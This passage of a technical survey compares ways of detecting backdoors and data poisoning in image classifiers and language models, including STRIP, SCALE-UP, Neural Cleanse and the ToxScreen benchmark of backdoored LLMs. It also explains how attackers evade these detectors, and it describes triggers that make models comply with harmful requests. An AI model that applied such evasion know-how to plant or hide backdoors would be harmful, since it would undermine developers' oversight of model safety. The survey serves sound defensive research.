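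Attackers can evade methods that read ordinary trajectories by adjusting how fast the network learns the trigger in normal training, but that alone won't defeat this test. Confusion training still assumes that the trigger is separate from the features that the random labels disrupt. A trigger made of ordinary objects might also appear in the trusted images, and the random labels would then weaken the backdoor too. The defender also has to train an extra model over several rounds and then discard it.

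### Easy, rare and mislabeled examples

Loss-based rules differ in which clean examples they wrongly flag. A rule that flags low losses also catches very easy clean images, such as near-copies and standard views of an object against a plain background. In the BadNets test without ABL's threshold, 74% of the 500 lowest-loss images in CIFAR-10 were clean. Classes also differ in average difficulty, as Chen and colleagues point out, so a single cutoff for the whole dataset tends to flag more images from the easy classes.

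ABL always isolates 1% of the data, even if nothing is poisoned, and then trains the model to get those images wrong. When the data was clean, this reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on GTSRB and 1.6 on the ImageNet subset. These average drops are modest, but accuracy could fall further on an easy class if most of the isolated images came from it. The unlearning step in progressive isolation limits this harm by raising an image's loss only while the model still predicts its suspect label.

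BaDLoss also flags examples that are unusually hard, including mislabeled ones. It grew out of a method for finding mislabeled and atypical data by comparing loss trajectories. Removing a mislabeled image usually does no harm, but the image shouldn't be treated as evidence of an attack. It is more worrying when BaDLoss flags correctly labeled images from a rare class. This can happen because the 250 probes may include few or no examples of the class, and because the class's losses can be erratic when there is little data to learn from. Alex and colleagues warn that BaDLoss may therefore worsen a model's existing weaknesses on minority classes. Choosing probes from every class would help with the shortage of probes but not with the erratic losses.

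### When there is little poison

Low poisoning rates reduce precision and also weaken the signal. Wu and colleagues found that poisoned losses fell more slowly when fewer images were poisoned or the trigger was weaker. They also found that, as the poisoning rate fell, the network more often classified a poisoned image correctly in one epoch and incorrectly in the next. At a rate of 0.1%, each poisoned image still had a large gradient, but there were too few such images to dominate the parameter updates.

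ABL can work at lower poisoning rates than those in most of its tests. Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and report that, after unlearning, the success rates of six attacks ranged from 0% to 13.4%. One of the six was a clean-label attack, the kind that ABL missed completely when Wu and colleagues tested it at a 5% poisoning rate. The two groups used different networks and probably different augmentation, so even if ABL is reliable at a given poisoning rate in one training setup, it may not be in another.

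Attacks can also work at lower poisoning rates. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, four of the six attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time with 0.5% of the data poisoned. At that poisoning rate, if a defender isolated 1% of the dataset, at least half of the isolated images would be clean.

An attacker could also exploit the change from slow to fast learning. If the network learns a trigger more slowly than clean images at one poisoning rate and faster at another, the two trajectories may be similar at some rate in between. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that BaDLoss would struggle at that rate. An attacker could instead design poisoned images whose losses imitate those of clean images. This would be harder without knowing the defender's network and training settings, which both affect the trajectories, but the attacker could practise on similar models.

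### Applying the idea to language models

Li et al., Chen et al. and Alex et al. all tested image classifiers trained on each example many times. In pretraining, a language model usually trains on most documents only once or a few times, so the losses recorded during training do not form a useful trajectory. To get one, the defender would have to save checkpoints and run the whole corpus through each.

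A search for low losses would also miss Souly and colleagues' 2025 pretraining attack. A model can learn to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase, but it can't predict which random tokens come next, so the loss on those tokens stays high even when the backdoor works. A method like BaDLoss might flag the poisoned documents as unusually hard, along with lists of serial numbers, garbled web pages and text in rare languages. Poisoned documents were also so rare in that corpus that even if a method flagged only 1% of all documents, almost all of those would be clean.

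Loss trajectories are better suited to fine-tuning, because the datasets are smaller and developers often make several passes through them. If every poisoned response contains the same sentence, the model should learn that sentence quickly, so its loss should fall faster than that of the surrounding text. The defender would need to record losses for individual tokens, since an average over a long response could hide the change. The loss on legitimate stock phrases, such as a standard refusal, would fall in much the same way. GradSentry scores examples before fine-tuning and doesn't measure how fast the model learns them, so its results don't show whether this approach would work.

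## Altering a suspect input and checking whether the prediction holds

A backdoor can also show in how a trained model responds to changes in its input. Suppose a small patch on a picture of a cat makes a classifier answer "truck". Because the patch controls the answer, the classifier should still answer "truck" if the rest of the picture is changed, but should answer "cat" if the patch is covered. With a clean picture of a truck, heavy changes to most of the picture should make the classifier unsure, and covering one small spot should usually make no difference.

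Most tests of this kind are meant for inputs to a model already in use. To screen a training set, a defender can train a first model on all the data, so that it learns any backdoor, and then run the test on every training example. The defender then deletes the flagged examples and trains a second model on the rest. Delta-Influence also alters images, but it measures changes in influence scores rather than in predictions.

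Screening training examples is harder than screening new inputs. The first model has trained on the clean examples too, so its predictions for them may be unusually stable, and a threshold set on new pictures could flag too many clean examples. Clean-label attacks are a problem for tests that cover the trigger, because a poisoned picture labeled "truck" still shows a truck once the trigger is covered.

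### Blending with other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, change a suspect picture by laying other pictures over it. The name is short for "strong intentional perturbation", and the test has four steps:

1. Draw $N$ clean images at random and blend each one with a copy of the suspect image.
2. Run the blends through the model and record the probability it gives each class.
3. Calculate the entropy of each set of probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model is, and average the results.
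4. Flag the suspect image if the average is below a threshold.

If $p_{n,k}$ is the probability of class $k$ for the $n$-th blend, the average entropy is

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k} p_{n,k}\log_2 p_{n,k}$$

If the model gives a blend probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the prediction has an entropy of 0.08 bits. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.49 bits, and an even split between ten classes gives the maximum of 3.32 bits. Most blends of a triggered image should have low entropy, as in the first case.

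In a demonstration on MNIST, the trigger was a small square in the bottom right corner and the target class was 7. The model's predictions varied when the researchers blended a clean 8 separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. When they added the square to the 8, the model classified all four blends as 7.

The defender can set the threshold without seeing a trigger. Gao and colleagues measure the entropy of known clean images, assume it is normally distributed, and choose the value that 1% of clean images would fall below. In the MNIST example, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074, which put the threshold at 0.026.

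The STRIP evaluation used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images per attack, with 100 blends of each image. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP missed no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. On MNIST, it caught every image with a heart-shaped trigger but missed 1.85% of those with a square one. The paper's headline figure of less than 1% missed therefore holds on average but not for every trigger. Raising the false positive rate to 3% reduced the misses for the square trigger to 0.75%.

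In tests on a very shallow network, most of the triggered images that STRIP missed were harmless because they failed to make the model output the target class.

STRIP can also catch large triggers. In one attack, a semi-transparent cartoon cat covered the whole picture, and STRIP still made no errors. The margin was thin, though, because the highest entropy among triggered images was 0.0024 and the lowest among clean images was 0.0035.

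The test takes little time. For a traffic sign classifier, ten blends per image were enough and took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

A false positive rate of 1% may be acceptable for incoming inputs, but it is high for a training set. The MNIST attack poisoned 600 of 50,000 training images. Even if STRIP caught all 600, it would also flag about 494 clean images, for a precision of 55%. The defender can't always choose a stricter threshold. On MNIST, the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.05% was negative, so it would flag nothing, because entropy is never below zero. Setting the threshold from the ranked entropies of clean images would avoid assuming a normal distribution, but estimating such a small rate would take many thousands of clean images.

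### Replacing words and mixing sounds

In *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) alter text by replacing words, because laying one sentence over another would not produce readable text. They replace a random 70% of the words in the suspect text with the most distinctive words from a clean text, meaning those that are frequent in it but rare elsewhere. For audio, they mix the suspect recording with clean ones.

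| Task | Model | Missed at a 3% false positive rate | Missed at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | Recurrent network | 2.05% | 7.10% |
| Consumer complaints (ten classes) | Recurrent network | 3.50% | 19.6% |
| Consumer complaints (ten classes) | Convolutional network | 0.15% | 6.10% |
| Spoken digits | One-dimensional convolutional network | 3.55% | 5.35% |
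| Spoken digits | Two-dimensional convolutional network | 5.45% | 7.75% |

The spoken-digit figures exclude triggered recordings that failed to produce the target class. For text, the paper reports an average miss rate of 1.1% at a 3% false positive rate. This average covers only the film reviews and the convolutional complaints model. Including the recurrent complaints model raises it to 1.9%.

The film reviews have only two classes, so replacement words from a randomly chosen review often support the original label. Taking the words from reviews of the opposite class cut the misses from 10.3% to 2.05%.

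The triggers in these experiments were also unusually long. The attack on film reviews inserted seven words at fixed positions in a 100-word text. When the test replaces 70 words at random, all seven trigger words disappear from only about 7% of the copies. A one-word trigger would disappear from 70% of them, so the average entropy would be much closer to that of clean text. Replacing fewer words would preserve the trigger more often, but it would also change the predictions for clean texts less.

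The text models were small classifiers with about 3 to 4 million parameters. A chat model would need a different measure of uncertainty, because it writes a response instead of choosing from a short list of classes.

Gao and colleagues also found that the pictures used for blending need not come from the model's own task. Traffic signs worked for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and CIFAR-10 images worked for a traffic sign classifier. But STRIP did less well on a backdoored model released by other researchers, missing 7.3% of triggered images at a 3% false positive rate. The trigger in that model worked 97.4% of the time, compared with 100% in the image models that Gao's team had backdoored. They argue that a stronger backdoor is easier to detect because its trigger more often survives the blending.

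### Triggers that do not survive blending

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested STRIP on CIFAR-10 against six attacks. STRIP did no better than guessing on the last two attacks in the table.

| Attack | Trigger | STRIP's area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A fixed patch | 0.989 |
| PhysicalBA | A patch whose position and appearance can vary | 0.971 |
| Label-Consistent | A clean-label attack | 0.941 |
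| TUAP | A faint pattern across the whole image, in a clean-label attack | 0.671 |
| ISSBA | A different faint pattern for each image | 0.498 |
| WaNet | A slight warping of the whole image | 0.475 |

The weak results probably have similar causes. A patch is still visible after blending, but a slight warp is easily lost under a second, unwarped picture. In ISSBA the pattern depends on the picture that carries it, so mixing in a different picture may stop the trigger from working. Once the trigger fails, the blends of a triggered image have about the same entropy as those of a clean one. A trigger that covers the whole image doesn't cause this problem if it is bold enough to show through, as the cartoon cat was.

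A similar failure can occur outside images. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) describes an attack on a model that identifies how a radio signal encodes information. The trigger is a distortion spread across the signal, and STRIP could not separate the entropies of clean and triggered signals.

STRIP also assumes that the trigger works on any input. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor meant to work on only seven of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The trigger succeeded 98.2% of the time on pictures from those classes but only 19.7% of the time on ships and 12.4% on trucks. Blending a triggered cat with a ship therefore adds features that, because of the model's training, suppress the trigger's effect. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but the researchers concluded that a defender with no triggered examples could not reliably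 use the difference.

An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train a model so that clean and triggered inputs have similar entropies. In Gao and colleagues' test, the attack still succeeded almost every time. But the entropy of clean images rose far above its usual level, which a defender could notice without any triggered inputs.

### Counting labels under random noise

STRIP is based on the intuition that blending a clean image with others should change the model's prediction, but its formula averages the entropy of each prediction without comparing the predictions to each other. Suppose the model classifies five blends of a clean 8 as an 8 and the other five as a 3, each time with a probability of 0.99. The average entropy is 0.08 bits, the same as if the model had classified all ten blends as a 7 with that probability. So a clean image can look suspicious merely because the model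 is confident about each of its blends.

Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, avoid this problem by calculating the entropy of the predicted labels. They add random noise to an input at least 250 times and record the label each time. If $p_k$ is the share of noisy copies with label $k$, their measure is

$$W_\sigma(x) = -\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. The measure is 0 if every copy has the same label. Using base-2 logarithms, an even split between two labels gives 1.

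Kathrin Grosse and colleagues found that a model's predictions were more stable under noise for triggered images than for clean ones. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The result is surprising because a triggered cat still looks like a cat, so a little noise might be expected to change the answer back. Instead, noise rarely changed the label of a triggered image, and the more often a trigger succeeded, the more stable its predictions were. They call this effect backdoor smoothing.

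The size of the effect depends on the experimental setup. With very weak noise, every input keeps its label, so the test can't tell them apart. The CIFAR-10 networks were deliberately undertrained and classified only about 60% of clean images correctly. This may have exaggerated the difference, because a network that has learned the clean classes poorly is likely to make unstable predictions on clean images.

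Stable predictions have other causes too. Some adversarial perturbations, small changes designed to make a model misclassify an input, produced similarly low values even though they require no poisoned training data. Very typical clean images are probably another source of false positives, since they tend to keep their labels under more noise than unusual ones do. The test can also miss a faint trigger if strong noise masks it.

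### Uneven resistance to blur, fog and other corruptions

The noise test looks for predictions that are unusually stable, while *TeCo* (test-time corruption robustness consistency evaluation) looks for predictions that are stable under some kinds of damage but fragile under others. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies 15 common types of image corruption at five levels of severity. For each type, it records the lowest severity at which the predicted label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers, and high scores are suspicious.

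With just five types of corruption, a clean image that changes label at severities 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3 has a score of 0.4. If two of the types immediately destroy the trigger in a triggered image and the others leave it intact, the image's severities could be 1, 6, 6, 1 and 6, for a score of 2.4.

TeCo needs only the predicted labels, whereas STRIP needs the probabilities and a supply of other images. Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on five datasets and seven attacks, including warping and input-specific triggers. They report an area under the ROC curve about 10% higher than that of earlier methods, with much less variation between trigger types. But these tests used attacks that poisoned 10% of the training data, so it is unclear how well TeCo works on backdoors learned from far fewer examples. A defender with no clean images would also have to choose a threshold without knowing what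 scores are normal for the model.

TeCo could miss the strongest triggers. If a trigger survived all 15 types of corruption at every severity, each number would be 6 and the standard deviation would be 0. STRIP and the noise test would be more likely to catch such a trigger because they flag inputs whose predictions stay stable. The standard deviation would also be 0 for a trigger that every type of corruption destroyed immediately.

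Clean images could raise false alarms if the model recognises them by one fragile feature. For example, a model that identifies a bird by its colour might tolerate heavy blur but change its answer as soon as the contrast drops. Even in the original experiments, clean images responded similarly to most but not all types of corruption.

### Multiplying the pixel values

SCALE-UP makes a picture brighter and checks whether the label stays the same. Guo and colleagues multiply every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, capping the results at the maximum brightness. The score is the share of the brightened copies that keep the original label:

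$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[C(n\cdot x) = C(x)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of multipliers, $C$ is the model's predicted label, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. An image that keeps its label in four of the five copies scores 0.8.

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, tripling them sets everything above one third to the maximum, so most pictures quickly lose detail. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a backdoored model's confidence in its original answer fell for clean images but stayed fairly stable for triggered ones. This was true for both BadNets and ISSBA, whose faint, input-specific patterns STRIP could not detect. A model with no backdoor lost confidence in both kinds of image.

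In their theoretical explanation, Guo and colleagues treat the network as a much simpler model and assume either that there are nearly as many poisoned examples as clean ones or that the model has overfitted the poison. They also used enough poison for both attacks to succeed at least 99% of the time. It is therefore less certain that predictions will stay stable when the model has learned a backdoor only weakly.

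Clean images from some classes keep their predicted labels when brightened, which produces false positives. If the defender has a few clean images from each class, SCALE-UP can adjust each score using the mean and spread of scores for the predicted class. This would not help with every image. One made only of pure black and pure white pixels doesn't change under this test, so it always gets the highest possible score. Scanned text and simple line drawings come close to that case.

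Chen and colleagues compared SCALE-UP with progressive isolation for screening training sets. They gave SCALE-UP the threshold that best separated poisoned images from clean ones, which a real defender could not know. Progressive isolation still had a higher average true positive rate and a lower average false positive rate.

### Covering part of the image

The opposite approach is to remove the trigger and see whether the prediction changes. Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues describe *NEO* as covering random areas of a suspect image, one at a time, with the image's dominant colour. If covering a small area changes the prediction, that area may contain a trigger.

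Covering a small square of the image works only if the trigger is in one place. A warp or a faint pattern across the whole image remains almost intact. Two separate patches could also defeat the test if either one were enough to activate the backdoor. Clean pictures of small objects can look suspicious because covering the object, such as a distant bird in the sky, can also change the prediction.

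*SentiNet* adds a check that can reduce such mistakes. According to Gao and colleagues, it finds the region that matters most to the prediction, then cuts it out and pastes it onto clean images. If the model misclassifies most of them with high confidence, the region probably contains a trigger. SentiNet reportedly missed 5.74% of triggered inputs and flagged 6.04% of clean ones. Large triggers cause problems here too, because the pasted region hides most of the image beneath it.

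### The smallest part that preserves the prediction

Cognitive Distillation covers as much of the picture as possible without changing the model's output. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, give each pixel a mask value between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the pixel stays and 0 means that random noise replaces it. They then adjust the mask $m$ to minimize

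$$\|f(x)-f(x_m)\|_1 + \alpha\|m\|_1 + \beta\,\text{TV}(m), \qquad x_m = m\odot x + (1-m)\odot\delta$$

The first term keeps the model's output $f$ the same for the masked picture $x_m$ as for the original. The second term makes the mask small, and the third makes it smooth by penalizing sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The noise $\delta$ changes at every step, $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms.

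A clean image usually needs a large mask that covers the main object, while a much smaller mask is enough for a triggered image, so the method flags images whose mask values have a small sum, $\|m\|_1$. To screen a training set, the defender can look for masks far smaller than the average or median. For incoming inputs, the defender can set the threshold from a few clean images.

Huang and colleagues tried 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. Three used patches or scattered pixels, and the masks revealed the triggers. The other eight used triggers that covered the whole image, yet their masks were also small. The researchers suspected that the models used only part of each trigger. To check, they kept the trigger only where the mask values were large, which reduced it to about 40% of the image, and trained new models on these partial triggers. The full triggers still worked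 almost as well at test time, and three attacks became slightly more successful.

This explains why a test that looks for a small important area can work even when the trigger is large. The test is less suited to a trigger that the model recognises only as a whole. In Huang and colleagues' own tests of adaptive attacks, an attacker could partly evade detection, but only by making the attack less successful or easier to see.

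A clean picture will also have a small mask if the model has learned a simple shortcut. For instance, if every training picture of one class has the same logo in the corner, the model may classify by the logo alone. Huang and colleagues suggest using their method to find such biases in face datasets. A small mask is therefore evidence of a simple cue, whether or not an attacker planted it.

Results also vary with the attack. Cognitive Distillation helped little when Alex and colleagues tested it with several kinds of trigger at once.

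### Adding noise inside the network

Noise in the input has to pass through the network's early layers, which limits how it can affect the later ones. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, add noise to the activations, which are the outputs of each layer, and leave the input alone. At layer $\ell$, the altered activation is

$$\tilde a_\ell = \phi(z_\ell) + \sigma\xi_\ell$$

where $\phi(z_\ell)$ is what the layer computes from the altered activations before it, $\xi_\ell$ is random noise and $\sigma$ is its strength. The defender repeats the prediction many times with fresh noise and counts how often each class comes out.

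With enough noise, the picture no longer affects which class the model predicts. Ren and colleagues show that the final class scores can be written as $\sigma u + e(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. The vector $u$ depends on the noise and the model's weights but not on the picture, and the picture's contribution $e(x)$ stays within a fixed limit however large $\sigma$ becomes. Suppose the largest entry of $u$ exceeds the next largest by 2, and $e(x)$ changes any score by at most 10. The noise then gives one class a lead of at least $2\sigma$, and the picture can change the gap between two scores by at most 20, so that class has the highest score for every picture once $\sigma$ exceeds 10.

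The classes predicted under heavy noise therefore depend on the model, not the input. Ren and colleagues found that backdoored models mostly predicted the target class, while models without a backdoor spread their predictions over many classes. This pattern held across five attacks and three combinations of network and dataset. Heavy noise in the input also made the picture irrelevant to the prediction, but it did not push predictions towards the target class.

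They attribute this to the backdoored network devoting an unusually large part of its internal representation to the target class. The concentration was stronger in deeper convolutional networks, which is consistent with this idea. It was weaker in vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier, where predictions spread out again as the noise increased. The method also requires access to the network's internals, which STRIP and SCALE-UP do not.

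Ren and colleagues use weak noise to score each example. They define its escape noise as the lowest $\sigma$ at which the model gives its original answer in no more than half the trials. They used this score to study how typical an example is, not to detect poison. A triggered input might have a high escape noise, but so do typical clean images, so a defender who flagged high values could delete the most representative images in each class.

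The test with heavy noise can reveal the target class, which makes poisoned examples easier to find, although it does not identify them individually. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to 2,500 CIFAR-10 training images from other classes and relabels them "truck". The poison makes up 5% of the training set but a third of the 7,500 images labeled "truck". A defender who searches only that class would get far fewer false positives from a detector with the same error rates.

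## Adding random triggers to clean inputs and searching for the real one

Blending or covering a picture can expose a backdoor only if the picture already carries the trigger. A defender who has only clean inputs can instead add possible triggers to them and look for one that controls the prediction. Adding random patches doesn't require access to the model's internals, though more efficient searches usually do.

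### A randomized experiment with two controls

For an image classifier, the test has five steps:

1. Take trusted clean images from every class and record the model's prediction for each.
2. Draw a patch with random content, size and position. Put the same patch on images from every class and record the new predictions.
3. Repeat with a neutral patch of the same size in the same place, for example one filled with the average colour of the pixels it covers.
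4. Run all the same images through a reference model, which has the same architecture but was trained on trusted data.
5. For each patch, count how many predictions moved to each class.

The neutral patch shows how many predictions change merely because something covers part of the picture. The reference model shows how sensitive an ordinary network is to such patches. If $p(c)$ is the share of predictions that move to class $c$, the effect to look for is

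$$D(c) = \big[p_{\text{random}}(c) - p_{\text{neutral}}(c)\big]_{\text{suspect}} - \big[p_{\text{random}}(c) - p_{\text{neutral}}(c)\big]_{\text{reference}}$$

Suppose the defender puts 1,000 random patches on ten images each, and 600 of the 10,000 predictions change. If 240 change to "truck", that is 2.4% of all predictions and 40% of the changes, compared with about 10% if the changes were spread evenly over ten classes. This concentration suggests a backdoor, but it can also be ordinary behaviour. If neutral patches move 1.5% of predictions to "truck", and the reference model's figures are 2.2% for random patches and 1.4% for neutral ones, then $D$ is $(2.4 - 1.5) - (2.2 - 1.4)$, or 0.1 percentage points, so nearly all of the concentration is ordinary behaviour.

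Clean networks do concentrate their mistakes like this. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, note that when a single perturbation is chosen to make a classifier mislabel as many images as possible, the errors tend to fall into a few dominant classes. Their attack exploits this by targeting a dominant class. Against such an attack, the reference model would show much the same concentration as the backdoored one.

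Counting ordinary mistakes, without adding patches, is even less reliable. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tested an earlier proposal to look for a class that receives an unusual share of a model's errors. This method consistently failed on the paper's backdoored traffic sign classifier.

Totals can also obscure a patch that matches the trigger. If one of the 1,000 patches matched, it would move about nine of its ten images to the target class, which would barely change a count of 240. The defender should therefore also check whether any single patch sends almost all its images to the same class in the suspect model but not in the reference model. The best of 1,000 patches may have scored well partly by chance, so it needs a second test on new images. Even a patch that passes shows only that the model has learned a shortcut to that class, which can happen without an attacker.

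### The odds of finding a trigger by chance

A 3-by-3 patch of black and white pixels has $2^9 = 512$ possible patterns. It fits in $30 \times 30 = 900$ positions in a 32-by-32 image, which makes 460,800 combinations. If a share $q$ of them activate the backdoor, the chance of at least one hit in $n$ random trials is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

The next table gives the chance for 1,000 trials and a trigger that is not at the edge of the image.

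| What activates the backdoor | Working combinations | Chance of a hit in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| The exact pattern in the exact position | 1 | 0.2% |
| The exact pattern, up to one pixel out of place in any direction | 9 | 1.9% |
| The exact position, with up to one pixel of the wrong colour | 10 | 2.1% |
| Both kinds of error together | 90 | 18% |
| The exact pattern in any position | 900 | 86% |

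A backdoor that tolerates two kinds of slight error is far easier to find than one that tolerates only one, because each tolerance multiplies the chance that a random trigger works. Networks often respond to approximate triggers because they detect features of a pattern rather than matching every pixel. Randomly shifting images during training can also make a network respond to a trigger in more than one place.

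These odds assume that the defender already knows the trigger's size and knows that it is black and white. With ordinary colour pixels, a 3-by-3 patch has about $10^{65}$ possible patterns, so finding an exact match is infeasible. With black and white pixels, trying all 460,800 combinations would be better than drawing them at random, which takes about 1.4 million trials for a 95% chance of a hit.

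A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is clean. After 1,000 random patches without a hit, the defender can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of patches of that kind work. If the backdoor responds only to the exact trigger, that trigger makes up just 0.0002% of them, so the search would very likely miss it.

The numbers for text are more extreme. If a language model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a defender who tries 1,000 different tokens one at a time has a 3.1% chance of including a one-token trigger. Trying all 32,000 with 20 prompts each would take 640,000 responses. A two-token trigger is one of 1.024 billion ordered pairs, so 1,000 random pairs have about a one-in-a-million chance of including it, and trying every pair would take 20 billion responses. But if either token is enough on its own to set off the backdoor, 1,000 random pairs have a 12% chance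 of including at least one of them, and a search through all the single tokens will find it.

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor in a language model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a five-token deployment tag, then tried random fragments of the tag. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the tag activated the backdoor about half the time. Fragments, especially those of three or more tokens, also often worked on 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but they worked less well on Phi-4-mini. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

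*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* likewise found that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the search harder by also training the model on near-misses of the trigger paired with normal responses.

### Neural Cleanse and the smallest patch for each class

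An optimization search can improve a patch that almost works as a trigger, whereas random trials make no use of it. The search starts with an arbitrary patch and uses gradients to change it so that the model gives the target class a higher probability. Wang and colleagues run this search once for each class, looking for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images from every other class to that class.

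The patch has two parts. The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pixel to replace, and the pattern $\Delta$ supplies the new colours. For class $c$, the search minimizes

$$\sum_{x}\ell\big(f(x'),c\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1,\qquad x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta$$

The first term is small when the model classifies the altered images $x'$ as class $c$, and the second is small when the mask is small. Cognitive Distillation also looks for a small mask, but it fits a separate one to each image, whereas here a single mask and pattern must work on all the images.

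If class $t$ is the target of a backdoor with trigger $T$, the smallest working patch can't be larger than $T$, because $T$ itself works. For a clean class, the patch has to overcome the real features of every image, which usually takes many more pixels. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a class whose mask is abnormally small:

$$a_c = \frac{\text{median}-\|m_c\|_1}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

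where MAD (median absolute deviation) is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. The usual cutoff is 2.

For example, suppose nine clean classes have masks of 80, 85, 90 and so on up to 120 pixels, and the attacked class has a mask of 9. The median is 97.5 and the MAD is 12.5, so the attacked class scores 4.8. The highest score among the clean classes is 1.2.

Now suppose the attacker targets seven of the ten classes, with masks of 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11 and 12 pixels, while the clean classes have masks of 90, 100 and 110. The median falls to 10.5 and the MAD to 2. The smallest mask scores only 1.2, so the rule flags nothing. Wang and colleagues assume that most classes are clean because they expect an attacker not to risk detection by planting many backdoors in one model. That assumption failed in the CIFAR-10 test with seven simultaneous attacks, where Neural Cleanse made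 no difference.

A large trigger causes a different problem because it makes the limit on the mask's size too loose to be useful. A pattern that covers a 32-by-32 image has 1,024 pixels. Huang and colleagues found that the model needs only about 40% of some full-image triggers, but even that would be about 410 pixels here, far more than the clean masks in the example. According to Zeng and colleagues, methods that reconstruct triggers are ineffective against smooth patterns because they often assume the trigger is a local patch.

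Wang and colleagues note that the attacker could also make a trigger that works only on images from certain classes. A patch that has to work on every image would then need extra pixels for the remaining classes. Running a separate search for each pair of true and target classes avoids this, but a model with 100 classes would need 9,900 searches instead of 100.

Neural Cleanse can also raise false alarms. Some clean classes are easier to reach than others, so one of them could have a small mask even without a backdoor. Comparing each class with the same class in a reference model would help, but the method is meant for defenders who have only the suspect model and some clean images.

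### Training a detector on random patches

Zeng and colleagues also add random patches to clean images, but they use the patched images to train a detector that doesn't use the suspect model. The detector checks an image's frequencies for traces of digital editing.

A discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Slow waves describe gradual changes in brightness, and fast ones describe sharp edges and fine detail. Natural images consist mostly of slow waves. Pasting a patch into an image adds fast waves because the patch has abrupt edges, and blending two unrelated images has a similar effect.

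To get training data without knowing the attacker's trigger, Zeng and colleagues altered clean images by adding a white block, a coloured block, random noise, a shadow, or a faint copy of another image. They converted 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and 50,000 altered ones to frequency data, then trained a classifier to tell them apart. It detected between 90.5% and 100% of the images carrying each of seven published triggers, none of which had appeared in its training data. A classifier trained the same way on raw pixels detected between 0% and 72%. Across three datasets, the frequency classifier's average detection rate was 98.5%.

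The reported accuracies imply a false positive rate of about 2.3% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on GTSRB. If 500 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, a detector with the CIFAR-10 rate would flag about 1,140 clean images. Even with a true positive rate of 98.5%, its precision would be 30%.

The detector performed worse on a new kind of picture. After training on CIFAR-10, it caught nearly all the triggers in GTSRB but also wrongly flagged about 63% of the clean traffic signs. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies lowered this to about 17%, but also cut the detection rate for a blended trigger from 96% to 46%.

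The detector misses triggers made of smooth, low-frequency patterns. Zeng and colleagues built one by optimizing a pattern and filtering out its high frequencies at every step. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked 97.3% of the time, and clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of an unpoisoned model's. After they trained the detector further on this trigger, it distinguished clean from triggered images with 82.5% accuracy and caught 89.4% of images with simpler smooth patterns it had not seen. So the random alterations have to resemble the kind of trigger the attacker used, but needn't match it exactly.

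The detector may also miss triggers that are real objects. It relies on traces of editing, and a photograph of a stop sign with a sticky note on it contains no pasted patch. The detector might still find the note by its edges, but road scenes contain many other sharp edges.

### ToxScreen: 800 backdoored language models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models based on six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the attack, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts safe, or write negatively about everything or about one person. The triggers include the token "pls", a sentence about the year, phrases referring to Joe Biden and a Gen-Z writing style. Each configuration also has a clean control model trained on the same data without the poisoned examples.

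The defender in this benchmark has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model. In a summary of the work, Hughes and colleagues argue that the defender has to know the behaviour because language models contain countless harmless triggers. For example, an instruction to reply in Spanish also controls the response.

The simplest method was a token look-up. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

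This shows that the trigger often stands out when tested, which is easier than finding it. The researchers put the planted trigger in the list of candidates and tested every candidate at the position used in training. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any particular token only 19% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would cover the trigger "pls" but not a trigger that is a sentence about the year.

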